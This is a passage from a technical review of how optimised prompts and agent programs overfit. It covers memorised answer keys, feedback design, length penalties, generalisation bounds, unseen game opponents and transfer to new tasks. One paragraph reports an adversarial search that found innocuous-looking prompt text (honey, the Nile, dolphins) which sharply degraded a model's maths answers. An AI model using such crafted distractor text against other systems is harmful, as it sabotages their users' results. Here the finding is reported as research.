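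To separate the two explanations, Lumer and colleagues ran the starting and selected prompts on the 24 training questions, where an answer key should help most. The selected prompt scored 0.090 higher than the starting prompt, about the same gain as on new topics and far less than the 0.202 gain on the validation set. The gain was 0.089 on the twelve questions from topics whose answers the prompt contained word for word, and 0.090 on the other twelve. They concluded that the answer key did not improve the score and that the gap came from choosing the best of several candidate prompts on a small set with a noisy judge.

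The conclusion about the gap is probably right, but the split between training and validation questions is stronger evidence for it than the test on training questions. The rewriting model received records only from training questions, and the validation set shared no topics with them. Even a perfect key to the training questions could not have supplied the answer to a validation question, so the key could hardly have caused the validation gain.

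Selection can account for much of the gap. On the test set, the change in reward varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.32. With 24 questions, the best of seven equally good prompts would therefore appear about 0.06 better than the starting prompt on average. The validation gain also has a standard error of about 0.065, so a gap of 0.123 is unremarkable. The large differences between the three runs are weaker evidence against memorisation. Lumer and colleagues argued that memorised text should have a stable effect, but each run selected a different prompt, and gaps measured on 24 questions would be unstable whatever the cause.

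It is less certain whether the key raised scores on the training questions. Each prompt was run once on each question. If the training questions varied as much as the test questions did, the 95% interval for the gain of 0.090 is about −0.04 to 0.22. The comparison between the two groups of twelve is weaker still, and the key could have added 0.2 on the memorised topics without producing a detectable difference.

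The key could also do little to improve accuracy, because the agent already answered 22 of the 24 training questions correctly with the starting prompt. It answered 22 with the selected prompt too. The rest of the reward depended on citations, and knowing the answer in advance helps only a little with those. The experiment therefore shows little about tasks in which the agent cannot find the answer without a memorised key.

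The most direct test would compare the selected prompt with and without its key on the training questions, with many repeats. Lumer and colleagues removed the key but scored the shortened prompt on 100 test questions. It averaged 0.731, compared with 0.684 for the starting prompt and 0.767 for the full one, so it kept 57% of the gain. Its differences from the starting prompt and the full prompt could both be due to chance, since both confidence intervals include zero.

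### An answer key for a card game

A poker deal corresponds to a topic in this design. An experimenter copying it would use 12 deals for training, 12 for development and 254 for the test, with about two versions of each, and would keep all versions of a deal in the same set. Agent-Pro's 16 versions of a deal share their community cards, so a note about the flop in one version would also reveal the flop in the other 15.

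The answer key would be a list of hole cards and the flops that followed them. Such a list could help a player greatly on the training deals, because a player cannot look up the next card as a research agent can look up an article. The list would help every time those deals were replayed. The finding that memorised answers gave no benefit is therefore unlikely to apply to replayed card games.

The experimenter could measure the list's effect by running the agent with and without it in the optimised prompt, on both training deals and new deals. If the list helps only on the training deals, the agent has memorised them. If removing it changes nothing on either set, the list only makes the prompt longer.

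A list of exact hands would do almost no damage on new deals. There are 1,326 possible pairs of hole cards, so a note about the king of spades and the two of hearts applies to one hand in 1,326. If the model shortens the note to "call with a king and a two", the rule applies to one hand in 83, which is 16 times as many. The shortened rule is also harder to spot than an exact copy because it looks more like strategy.

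### One overall score or several

The model that rewrites a prompt is more likely to find a general rule if its feedback identifies what went wrong. Lumer and colleagues tested this by running GEPA twice with each of four kinds of feedback and scoring all the resulting prompts the same way on 120 test questions.

| Feedback to the rewriting model | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores with reasons | 0.118 | 0.075 |
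| Separate scores, on a three-level scale | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Separate scores, averaged over three judgements | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One overall score | 0.040 | −0.021 |

With only an overall score, the optimised prompts did worse on the test, on average, than the starting prompt. That average comes from only two runs. In one, GEPA accepted no edit, so the gain was zero. The other must have lost about 0.04, which could be chance with 120 questions. There is stronger evidence that an overall score works less well than separate scores, since all three versions with separate scores gained between 0.059 and 0.079.

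Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, found that the effect depends on the optimising model and on the task. Their optimiser, ReAPO, is a single agent that studies records of failures and repeatedly revises one prompt. In one experiment they hid everything from it except the average score. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, this lowered scores by at most two points on four public benchmarks. With the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini, the score on a question-answering benchmark fell from 68.5% to 39.3%, because the optimiser never improved on the starting prompt.

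On less familiar office tasks, GPT-5 did much worse without the records. On meeting scheduling, the starting prompt scored 51.4%, the prompt optimised from average scores alone scored 36.1%, and the one optimised with full records scored 71.1%. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already knew how to do the public tasks and could write good advice without seeing any failures. An optimiser might similarly write sound poker advice from general knowledge, in which case its success would be weak evidence that it had learned from the games.

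The chips won or lost are a single score for the whole hand. A program with access to all the cards could give more detailed feedback, for instance by estimating how many chips each decision lost on average over the cards still to come. This would also reduce the danger of advice written with hindsight, because the estimate would not depend on the one flop that was dealt.

ReAPO is also evidence that prompts can generalise without a separate validation set. It selects the prompt with the highest training score, and its instructions discourage the optimiser from copying training questions, answers or reasoning. Dumitrescu and colleagues found no systematic sign of overfitting on held-out tasks. The prompts contained reusable procedures, such as dividing by n − 1 when estimating a variance from a sample. That rule applies to few mathematics problems but is correct wherever it applies, so a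 rule's narrowness alone does not prove overfitting.

The exception was a task in which the agent had to pass customers' requests to the right specialist. With GPT-4.1 Mini running the agent, ReAPO's prompts lowered the test score from 79.8% to 76.3%, or to 72.3% when the optimiser had seen only average scores. Selecting prompts by training score could not reveal this drop, because the training score had improved.

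### Filtering out narrow rules with TextReg

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, tried to prevent the problem during optimisation. Their example of a narrow rule comes from counting objects. "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" helps with a few questions, while an instruction to list every item before counting helps with all of them. They define the inefficiency of a prompt as

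I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope),

where a rule's scope is the degree to which it is relevant to an average input, from 0 to 1. A prompt of 300 tokens whose rules have an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 30. If the average scope is 0.2, the inefficiency is 240. TextReg never calculates this number, because nobody can measure scope directly. It uses a language model's judgement instead, in three stages:

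1. Before a rewrite, the model classifies each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and discards the last two. It also keeps a list of accepted rules and gives more weight to corrections that recur.
2. After a rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and the model judges whether the rules have become narrower. If so, the model writes instructions to shorten or generalise the prompt.
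3. The next rewrite follows these instructions as far as it can while still making the correction that the task requires.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects, then tested them on versions with five and seven. In one, the model works out the order of the objects from clues, and in the other it follows them through a series of swaps. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, which asks a model to criticise the outputs and then rewrites the prompt accordingly. TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the optimising model, so they also gave TextGrad extra calls to choose among eight rewrites at each step. The table gives average accuracy for four small models.

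| Puzzle | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad with extra calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Order, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

On the ordering puzzles, TextGrad's prompts did worse than a plain request to reason step by step, and TextReg's prompts mostly avoided that loss. On the swapping puzzles, TextReg's prompts beat the plain request by 12 points. TextReg led TextGrad by an average of seven points, but by just over two when TextGrad had extra calls. Much of TextReg's advantage therefore came from more computation, although it still led on all four puzzles after TextGrad had the extra calls.

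TextGrad's prompts had adapted to the easy version of the task rather than to individual puzzles, much as a poker prompt might adapt to a table of three players. On new puzzles with three objects, they scored 92.2% for ordering and 89.8% for swaps, which was better than the starting prompt and slightly better than TextReg's 91.5% and 86.0%. A held-out test with three objects would therefore have favoured TextGrad, because its weakness appeared only when the difficulty changed.

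All these puzzles require a single answer. Fu and colleagues did not study instructions for agents or prompts for longer exchanges, which they left to future work. A rule's scope would also be harder to judge in a game, because advice about the last round of betting can be essential even though many hands end before it.

### Length as a warning sign

In the same experiments, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens over 12 rewrites, while average accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8% for the two models that Fu and colleagues tracked. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens, with an accuracy of 47.0%. Length accounts for some of the problem, but the content of the added text accounts for more. Most of TextGrad's growth came in the first three rewrites, when accuracy rose slightly. Prompts from REVOLVE, another optimiser, were shorter than TextReg's but less accurate.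 Adding a length penalty to TextGrad raised its average by about two points, a third of TextReg's lead.

The length of a prompt is hard to interpret on its own. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were more accurate on average than those of MIPROv2, an optimiser that also adds worked examples, and up to 9.2 times shorter. Yet in the research experiment, GEPA more than tripled the length of the starting prompt and still improved results on new topics. The two longest candidates in that experiment scored 0.069 and 0.034 below their parent, but differences of that size are within the noise for 24 questions, so they aren't good evidence that the extra length lowered the scores.

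Irrelevant text in a prompt can sometimes do serious damage. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmless-looking additions that lowered a model's score. The search found a prompt with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. With this prompt, the model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The prompt came from a deliberate search for harm, but it shows that an unused answer key is not guaranteed to be harmless.

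### Why short or probable prompts should generalise

There is a mathematical reason to expect simple prompts to overfit less. The guarantee in the previous section applied only to a list of N candidates fixed in advance, so it failed when the optimiser used old scores to write new prompts. One solution is to put every possible prompt on the list, so that it already includes whatever the optimiser finds, however it used the scores.

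Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, began with a bound of this kind. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L prompts of L tokens, so with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln V + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of training examples. Shorter prompts have a smaller margin because there are fewer of them, and so fewer chances that one fits the examples by luck. The price of listing everything is high. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, reducing the margin to ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 58,000 examples.

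A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") lowers this price by treating prompts unequally. Before looking at any results, the experimenter gives each prompt p a prior probability P(p). In the simplest version, the experimenter then divides the permitted risk δ among the prompts in proportion to P, instead of equally. Probable prompts get a larger share of the risk and hence a smaller margin. Akinwande and colleagues used this form:

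true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(p)) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

They took P(p) to be the probability that a language model would write the prompt. The term ln(1/P(p)) is a sum over tokens, so it is small when the prompt is short or when each token is easy to predict from the ones before it. If each token has a probability of one in ten, a 100-token prompt needs about 12,000 examples for a margin of ten points, and a 10-token prompt needs about 1,800.

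The bound only limits how much a prompt can overfit, so a long prompt may still generalise well. It also gives no useful guarantee for a short rule drawn from very little data. "Call with 7-2" is only a few tokens long, but after one hand the margin is still far above 100%.

### What the bounds achieve, and where games differ

Akinwande and colleagues applied their bound to image classifiers that match each picture to the written description of a class. For ImageNet, the upper bound on error was 32%, within six points of the actual test error. The best earlier bound of the same type, calculated for a network's weights, was 93%.

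ImageNet provides far more examples than most people have when they optimise a prompt. Madras and colleagues used 150 to 300 examples in their hate-speech experiment. They first gave the language model a short description of the task, so that its prior made relevant prompts more probable. They then searched for the prompt with the lowest bound instead of the lowest training error. The search returned "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. The long prompt tuned for accuracy had a bound above 100% and a test error of 14.1%.

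A guarantee of at most 46.8% errors on a yes-or-no question is hardly useful, although getting any guarantee from so few examples is notable. Choosing a short, probable prompt may also have helped in practice, but the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

Both bounds assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The moves of a game do not meet this condition, because each move changes the positions that follow. A game of Balatro with hundreds of decisions therefore counts as one example. Whole games can meet the condition if the experimenter draws each seed independently, keeps the opponents fixed and rescales the final score to lie between 0 and 1. But n is then the number of games, which is very small. For a ten-token prompt with the probabilities above, the margin is 89 percentage points after 20 games and 18 after 500.

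Training on hands that Agent-Pro lost heavily also breaks the assumption, as does repeating games on the same seed. If an opponent learns during play, or the agent carries its memory from one game to the next, then even games with fresh cards aren't independent. A bound covers only the distribution that supplied the training games, so it isn't guaranteed to hold when the opponents change.

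## Opponents the agent has not met

An opponent responds to how the agent plays, whereas the next card in a deck is the same whether the agent bets or folds. A player who notices that the agent often folds, for example, can start to bluff more. Even an opponent that never learns will play differently against different agents, because its moves depend on theirs.

Opponents also have no natural distribution to sample from. In poker, an experimenter can shuffle the deck to get as many random deals as a test needs, but has to collect opponents one at a time. In a competition, the other players may choose their strategies after watching the agent. Agent-Pro's test used new hands but the same three opponents as in training.

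### How a perfect record can hide a weakness

Suppose an optimiser looks for the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It tests each strategy against ten simple players, seven that always throw rock and three that always throw paper.

| Strategy | Average against the ten | Against a newcomer who always throws scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −0.3 | +1 |
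| Always paper | +0.7 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.4 | 0 |
| Random, with equal chances | 0 | 0 |

"Always paper" beats seven of the ten players and draws with the other three, so the optimiser will choose it, and more games against the same ten would only confirm the choice. But a new player who always throws scissors would beat it every time, even though that player would do worse against the original ten than any other strategy in the table.

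Strength is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so strength is not transitive and the three cannot be ranked from best to worst.

Exploitability measures the weakness that the newcomer found. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the players take turns in each seat, it is

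exploitability(π) = max u(ρ, π), taken over every possible opponent ρ,

where u(ρ, π) is the average score of ρ against π. It cannot fall below zero, because an opponent can always copy π and break even. Random play has an exploitability of 0, and "always paper" has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

An average win rate depends on which opponents are in the pool, so it does not measure exploitability. If ten more rock players joined, the average for "always paper" would rise from 0.7 to 0.85, but its exploitability would still be 1. The worst result in the pool, here a draw, is a better guide, but it only sets a lower limit on exploitability. An experimenter can raise that limit by running the optimiser again with the finished policy as its only opponent.

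### Training partners and mixtures of opponents

Reinforcement learning researchers found this problem before anyone optimised prompts for games. The simplest way to train several agents together is for each to treat the others as part of its environment. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues observed that policies trained this way can overfit to the other agents' policies, and introduced a measure of the effect called joint-policy correlation.

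To calculate it, an experimenter trains the same pair of players several times from different seeds, then has the first player from each run play with the second player from every run. Let D be the average score of pairs that trained together and O the average score of pairs that did not. The proportion of the score lost with a stranger is

(D − O) / D.

If policies average 30 points with partners from the same run and 20 with partners from other runs, the loss is one third. Every policy contributes to both averages, so a difference in skill cannot explain the loss. You can make the same comparison with prompts from several runs of a prompt optimiser.

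Lanctot and colleagues' remedy is to train against a mixture of policies rather than a single partner. The method keeps a growing pool and repeats three steps:

1. All the policies in the pool play one another.
2. From the results, the program calculates an equilibrium mixture. This is a set of weights such that no policy in the pool would profit by playing against the mixture.
3. The program trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture and adds it to the pool.

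In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the best response is paper, which joins the pool. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it. A program that trained only against its latest champion would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, with each new champion beating the last.

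Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replaced the training in the third step with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the code or a description of the opponents in the mixture and writes a program to play against them. They tried this on rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, where a player can look for patterns in the other's past throws. They tested the resulting programs against 43 hand-written bots from international competitions. The table gives throws won minus throws lost per match.

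| How the strategy was produced | Average over the 43 bots | Result against the most damaging bot |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no information about opponents | +135 | −614 |
| One attempt, with descriptions of opponents | +130 | −67 |
| Repeated revision, with the code of five opponents | +160 | −38 |
| Evolutionary search over programs | +51 | −25 |
| Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning | −109 | −423 |

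The first two rows have almost the same average, but the model's strategies lost about nine times as heavily to their worst opponent when it wrote them without information about opponents. The last row used the same three steps with conventional training, so a mixture of opponents does not guarantee robust play. The difference between −38 and −25 is too small to interpret with five runs of each.

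The model also wrote better strategies when its prompt always included five opponents than when it included only those with a substantial weight in the equilibrium mixture. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the newest program often had nearly all the weight, so the prompt showed the model a single opponent and the model wrote a narrow counter to it.

### Capture the flag with five new opponents

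Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) directly tested play against new opponents in *Beyond Static Evaluation*. They are a different group from the one behind *The Optimizer Is the Agent*. Their game is a simulated contest between two teams of three boats. A team scores by taking the flag from the other half of the field and carrying it back to one of its own corners, while defenders tag intruders to send them home. Li and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, but the trained policies could not beat hand-written programs.

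They therefore evolved the programs themselves. A language model reads a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines and its results against each opponent, then writes a complete new version. The policy is code rather than a prompt, but it can overfit in the same way.

Their system, FAMOU, adds three mechanisms to this search. Each new champion joins the pool of opponents that later candidates face. The system also doubles the weight in the score of the opponent that the champion beats least often, and scales the others down to compensate. With five opponents at 20% each, the hardest would go to 40% and the other four to 15% each. If it stayed the hardest, the next doubling would take it to 80%. The published formula sets no limit on this weight, so a long plateau could turn the search towards a single opponent. Finally, FAMOU ranks candidates on three games per opponent but plays 20 per opponent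 before it confirms a champion.

Li and colleagues added the longer test because three-game scores were so noisy. In early experiments, the rank correlation between these scores and scores from 20 to 40 games was 0.11. The reported p-value of 0.69 implies that they compared only about 15 strategies. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6, and even 0.6 would leave a lot of room for selection bias.

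The experiment compared FAMOU with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two systems that never add their own champions to the opponents. Each system ran three times for 400 iterations with each of two language models. The final programs then played 20 games against each of ten opponents. Five had been used in the search: the competition's default bot and the four hand-written programs from which every run started. The other five, Reactive, Orbital, Vortex, Forcefield and Elite, were hand-written programs that played no part in choosing candidates. The table gives win rates, and some of those for seen opponents are calculated from the overall and unseen rates.

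| System and language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 points |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 points |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 points |
| FAMOU, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 points |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 points |
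| OpenEvolve, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 points |

ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek did best against the seen opponents but won only about a third of its games against the unseen ones. FAMOU led it by 27.5 points against the unseen opponents, with a standard error of about 5 points across runs. With Gemini, FAMOU's lead was 19.5 points and the standard error was about 10, so chance could explain the lead.

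FAMOU had the smallest drop with DeepSeek and the largest with Gemini, but with Gemini it still won the most games against unseen opponents. The other two systems dropped less with Gemini because they had won fewer games against familiar opponents.

### Were the unseen opponents stronger?

A drop in win rate could also mean that the new opponents were better players. Li and colleagues list approximate strengths for nine of the ten, ranging from 0.53 to 0.96 and averaging 0.79. The four hand-written programs in the search beat the default bot in about 85% to 100% of games, averaging 92.5%. If the listed strengths are also win rates against the default bot, the unseen opponents were weaker overall. But they do not define the scale, and in a game where strength is not transitive, results against one bot are poor predictors of results against other opponents.

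The default bot was one of the seen opponents and probably the easiest of the ten. If every evolved program beat it every time, ShinkaEvolve's win rate with DeepSeek against the other four seen opponents would be 72.5%, and FAMOU's would be 67.9%. Their drops would then be 38 and 6 points, so the default bot accounts for little of the difference between them.

Comparing the systems with each other gives better evidence than the listed strengths, because all the systems played the same ten opponents. With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve's win rate was four points above FAMOU's against the seen opponents and 27 points below it against the unseen ones. Stronger opponents would lower both win rates but would not normally reverse the order by so much, so ShinkaEvolve's programs had probably adapted to the opponents used in their search.

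The starting programs' scores against each group would help to show how hard the unseen opponents were, but Li and colleagues report only the best starting program's combined score of 0.145, with no breakdown by opponent. Win rate makes up 70% of this score and scoring margin 30%, so the program won at most 21% of its games.

The unseen opponents were also fairly similar to the seen ones, so the test covers new programs of familiar types. One of the starting programs assigned roles to its boats by auction, as Reactive does, and steered around enemies in a swirling pattern, as Vortex does. Li and colleagues also had the best programs from all six combinations play one another, and FAMOU with DeepSeek had the highest average win rate, 69.8%. In those matches OpenEvolve's programs beat ShinkaEvolve's when both used DeepSeek, despite scoring lower against the ten standard opponents.

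It is less clear which part of FAMOU made the difference. Li and colleagues removed its mechanisms in single runs with Gemini.

| Version of FAMOU | Combined score |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.521 |
| Champions not added to the opponents | 0.450 |
| No extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 |
| No longer test of champions | 0.385 |
| None of the three | 0.432 |

Removing only the longer test lowered the score more than removing all the mechanisms. This may mean that the mechanisms depend on one another, as Li and colleagues suggest, or it may be noise. The combined score had a standard deviation of 0.108 across the three full runs with Gemini, so two runs with the same setup would typically differ by about as much as the largest difference in the table. The p-value of 0.002 for the longer test comes from comparing two finished programs opponent by opponent, and a second pair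 of runs could produce a different result. The scores cover all ten opponents together, so they do not show which mechanism helped against the new ones.

FAMOU also played more games than the other systems, because Li and colleagues gave every system the same number of iterations rather than the same amount of computation. Some of its advantage may therefore come from measuring candidates more carefully.

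### Prompts trained against one opponent

In MEMO's search, each candidate prompt plays 50 games per generation against the same language model with a default prompt. The candidates do not play each other, although Xie and colleagues describe the search as a self-play tournament. The program rates each prompt by its estimated skill minus a penalty for uncertainty, so that three lucky wins do not put a prompt on top. Five generations of eight prompts each take 2,000 games, all against essentially one opponent.

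Xie and colleagues optimised prompts for GPT-4o mini in three separate runs. In the final test, they tested each result in 50 games against each of Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, which used default prompts and had taken no part in the optimisation. The table gives average win rates against these three models.

| Game | Default prompt | Request to reason step by step | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
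| Trading resources | 31.3% | 27.8% | 54.9% |
| Splitting two dollars | 32.2% | 25.7% | 52.4% |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 39.1% | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Briscola (an Italian card game) | 0.3% | 30.4% | 42.7% |
| SimpleTak (connecting two edges of a board) | 21.4% | 24.8% | 41.8% |

MEMO won more often than the default prompt in all five games. In Briscola, little of the improvement came from understanding opponents, since simply asking the model to reason step by step produced most of it.

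Two of the games allow a comparison between old and new opponents. In experiments to choose MEMO's settings, the optimised prompts won 61.1% of the two-dollar games and 56.4% of the poker games against the training opponent. Against the new models, they won 52.4% and 55.6%. A default prompt playing against itself wins half of its games if there are no draws. On that assumption, the gains over the default prompt were 11 and 6 points against the training opponent, and 20 and 17 points against the new models. So the new opponents were stronger, but the prompts do not seem to have fitted the old one at the expense of performance against the new ones. The results reported from the settings experiments were also the best ones, which would make the gains against the training opponent look larger than they were.

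Win rates differed widely between opponents, which the averages don't show. In the trading game, GPT-4o mini with MEMO's prompts won 54.9% of its games on average, but 94.0% against Gemini, 40.0% against Qwen3 and 30.7% against Grok. In SimpleTak, the win rate ranged from 18.0% to 62.0%.

Xie and colleagues emphasise that MEMO's results are stable, and in the trading game the standard deviation across the three runs was indeed only 2.7 points. Across the three opponents it was 34 points, so the average over them has a standard error of about 20 points as an estimate of performance against language models in general. More optimisation runs or more games per opponent would barely reduce this error.

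An agent can be tested on new questions without facing new opponents. *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, a student thesis by Reedi, evolved prompts for debating and tested the best 15 on unseen questions, but only in debates against one another. The average win rate within a closed group is always one half, so such a tournament can rank the prompts but cannot show how the group would do against outsiders.

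### Rankings that depend on the pool

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained neural networks to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player loses by drawing the exploding card without holding a card to defuse it. The agents learned mostly by playing earlier copies of themselves and a list of fixed opponents. Two of the training recipes, A and A-plus, differed in one setting. In A-plus, at least 40% of opponent choices came from the fixed list.

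The best 20 agents from all five recipes then played each other in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair. They also played a rule-based bot, a player that moved at random, and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 31B.

| Recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against the rule-based bot | Average place in the playoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 7.3% | 97.3% | 17.7 of 20 |
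| A | 14.8% | 95.4% | 14.0 of 20 |
| B-grpo (six teachers from one algorithm) | 11.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 of 20 |

On average, the three A-plus agents did better against every outside opponent than agents from any other recipe, but they finished 16th, 17th and 20th among the trained agents. Ananda Kumar's explanation is that an agent that mostly plays copies of itself learns to beat strong players with a similar style, while an agent that keeps meeting different players learns to handle unfamiliar ones. No experiment varied the 40% to test this, and each recipe had only one random seed.

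Only the language models were new opponents for A-plus. The rule-based bot and the random player were both on its fixed list, so its results against them partly reflect practice. The trade-off did not hold for every agent. The playoff winner, a B-grpo agent, beat the language models in 92.2% of games, while the best A-plus agents beat them in 92.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

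Among the top 20 agents, 15% of groups of three formed a circle in which each agent beat one of the others and lost to the other. If coin tosses decided every match-up, the figure would be 25%. Some of the circles must come from near-ties. But in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated agent won clearly, and chance alone would produce fewer than five such results.

Even with a fixed pool, the ranking depends on how wins are counted. In an earlier round with 50 agents, one agent came first by total games won but eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. Counting games rewards an agent for beating weak opponents by a large margin, which makes no difference when only the number of opponents beaten counts.

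### When the opponents are known

Adapting to particular opponents is a fault only if the agent will have to play others. A firm that negotiates with the same two suppliers every month does not need a prompt that works against everyone. For that firm's agent, D is the distribution of games against those two suppliers, and the right held-out test uses new deals with them.

The capture-the-flag competition comes close to this case. Each entry plays the ten best teams on the leaderboard immediately after submission, according to *FIRST CALL FOR PARTICIPATION* (2025) from AAMAS, the autonomous agents conference that runs the event. Entrants therefore know which teams their program will meet, and can submit another version if it does badly. But the leaderboard changes as other teams improve, so a program that exploits the current leaders may face different ones in the final, where the ten best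 teams at the end of the qualifying round play one another with real boats. In the 2026 competition, FAMOU's program came first in the boat round and third in simulation, against entries that Li and colleagues had not written.

How much exploitation is worthwhile depends on how likely a newcomer is. In the rock-paper-scissors example, "always paper" earns 0.7 per game from the ten known players and loses 1 to the scissors player. If a fraction q of its games are against the newcomer, its average is

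0.7(1 − q) − q,

which is positive as long as q is below 41%. Random play earns nothing from anybody. An agent that threw paper 20% of the time and played randomly otherwise would earn 0.14 from the known players and lose at most 0.2. The calculation assumes that the newcomer turns up by chance. If opponents can watch the agent first, they will choose scissors, and q may approach 100%.

An agent can avoid some of this trade-off by working out during play which opponent it faces. Hennes and colleagues had a language model write programs for matches of 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. They compared the programs with an equilibrium strategy that nobody can exploit over a single hand. Against a player who always calls, the evolved programs won 110 chips per match and the equilibrium strategy won 62. The programs lost only 4 chips per match to the equilibrium strategy.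 Against a player who folds whenever possible, however, they won 42 chips and the equilibrium strategy won 57.

The best program recorded how often its opponent folded and used that record to calculate the value of each raise. It stopped bluffing against the player who always calls and bluffed constantly against the one who folds. A prompt can include a similar rule, such as "Count how often each player folds to a bet, and bluff the ones who fold most", which can help at any table. By contrast, "The player on your left folds too often" is wrong as soon as somebody else sits there. To use the general rule, the agent needs enough hands against the same player and a harness that keeps the count. To test whether it can do so, an experimenter should include players whose habits did not appear in training.

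## New games and tasks

Most of a poker prompt still applies against new opponents, because the rules, legal moves and goal stay the same. In a game with different rules, much of the prompt refers to things that don't exist. Some of its advice might still help, and several recent experiments have looked for such advice.

### What advice can survive a change of rules

A new scenario changes the deal, the map or the opponents within one game, while a new game changes the rules, the controls or the goal. The distinction is not sharp, since two kinds of poker share the same ranking of hands, and the BabyAI tasks share a world but have different missions.

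Advice about how to proceed is more likely to help in a new game than advice about the details of an old one. "Call with 7-2", a note on who bluffs, and a list of what each key does in another game cannot help in a maze. "Try each control once and write down what it changed" and "Check that the last move did what you expected before you continue the plan" make sense in any turn-based game. However, a strong model may do these things without being told, so the advice most likely to carry over may also help the least.

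A test of transfer also needs many games, for the same reason that a test on new deals needs many deals. Suppose that an experimenter samples m games, plays n scenarios of each and repeats every scenario k times. The variance of the average score is then

G/m + B/(mn) + W/(mnk),

where G measures how much scores vary between games, and B and W are the variances between scenarios and between plays, as before. A thousand maps for each of five games shrink the last two terms almost to nothing and leave G/5 untouched.

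### Prompts moved between BabyAI tasks

After a new map, the next smallest change is a new mission on the same kind of map. Fernandes and colleagues took prompts that RAPOA had optimised for one BabyAI task and ran them on the others. The tasks overlap because every mission involves walking to an object, and three of the five always require picking one up. They therefore expected improvements in shared skills to carry over, but not task-specific rules.

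The prompt optimised for putting one object next to another, the hardest task, transferred best to other tasks. When optimised from the detailed starting prompt with the lenient gate, it scored 76.7% on its own task, 65.0% on opening doors and 90.8% on picking up an object. The starting prompt had scored 8.3%, 54.2% and 95.8% on these tasks. Each score comes from 120 games, so the drop on picking up could easily be chance, and the gain on doors is only suggestive. Even so, prompts optimised for opening doors at the acceptance threshold of 0.05 did no better on that task.

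Transfer in the other direction failed, with no prompt from another task scoring above 15% on putting objects together. None of the other four missions requires the agent to put anything down, so the model that wrote those prompts never read a record of an agent dropping an object in the wrong place. Prompts optimised for doors also helped little on other tasks, because the text added to them was about keys and locks.

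The hand-written starting prompt already explained how to win all five kinds of mission. An optimised prompt could therefore do well on door missions partly because the optimiser had kept those instructions. A prompt written from scratch for one mission might transfer less well to the others.

### An evolved harness on new command-line tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether whole harnesses transfer. Harness evolution is a search in which a model edits the harness over several rounds. Wang and colleagues criticised earlier studies for reporting a harness's score on the same tasks used to search for it, and for not checking whether extra attempts would have helped the agent as much.

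The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with automatic tests of the result. The original harness gave the model only a command shell. Wang and colleagues evolved it with an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering, after switching off its component that looks up harnesses other people have tuned for the benchmark. To measure transfer, they evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and scored it on the remaining 34.

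| Model | Original harness, new tasks | Evolved harness, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
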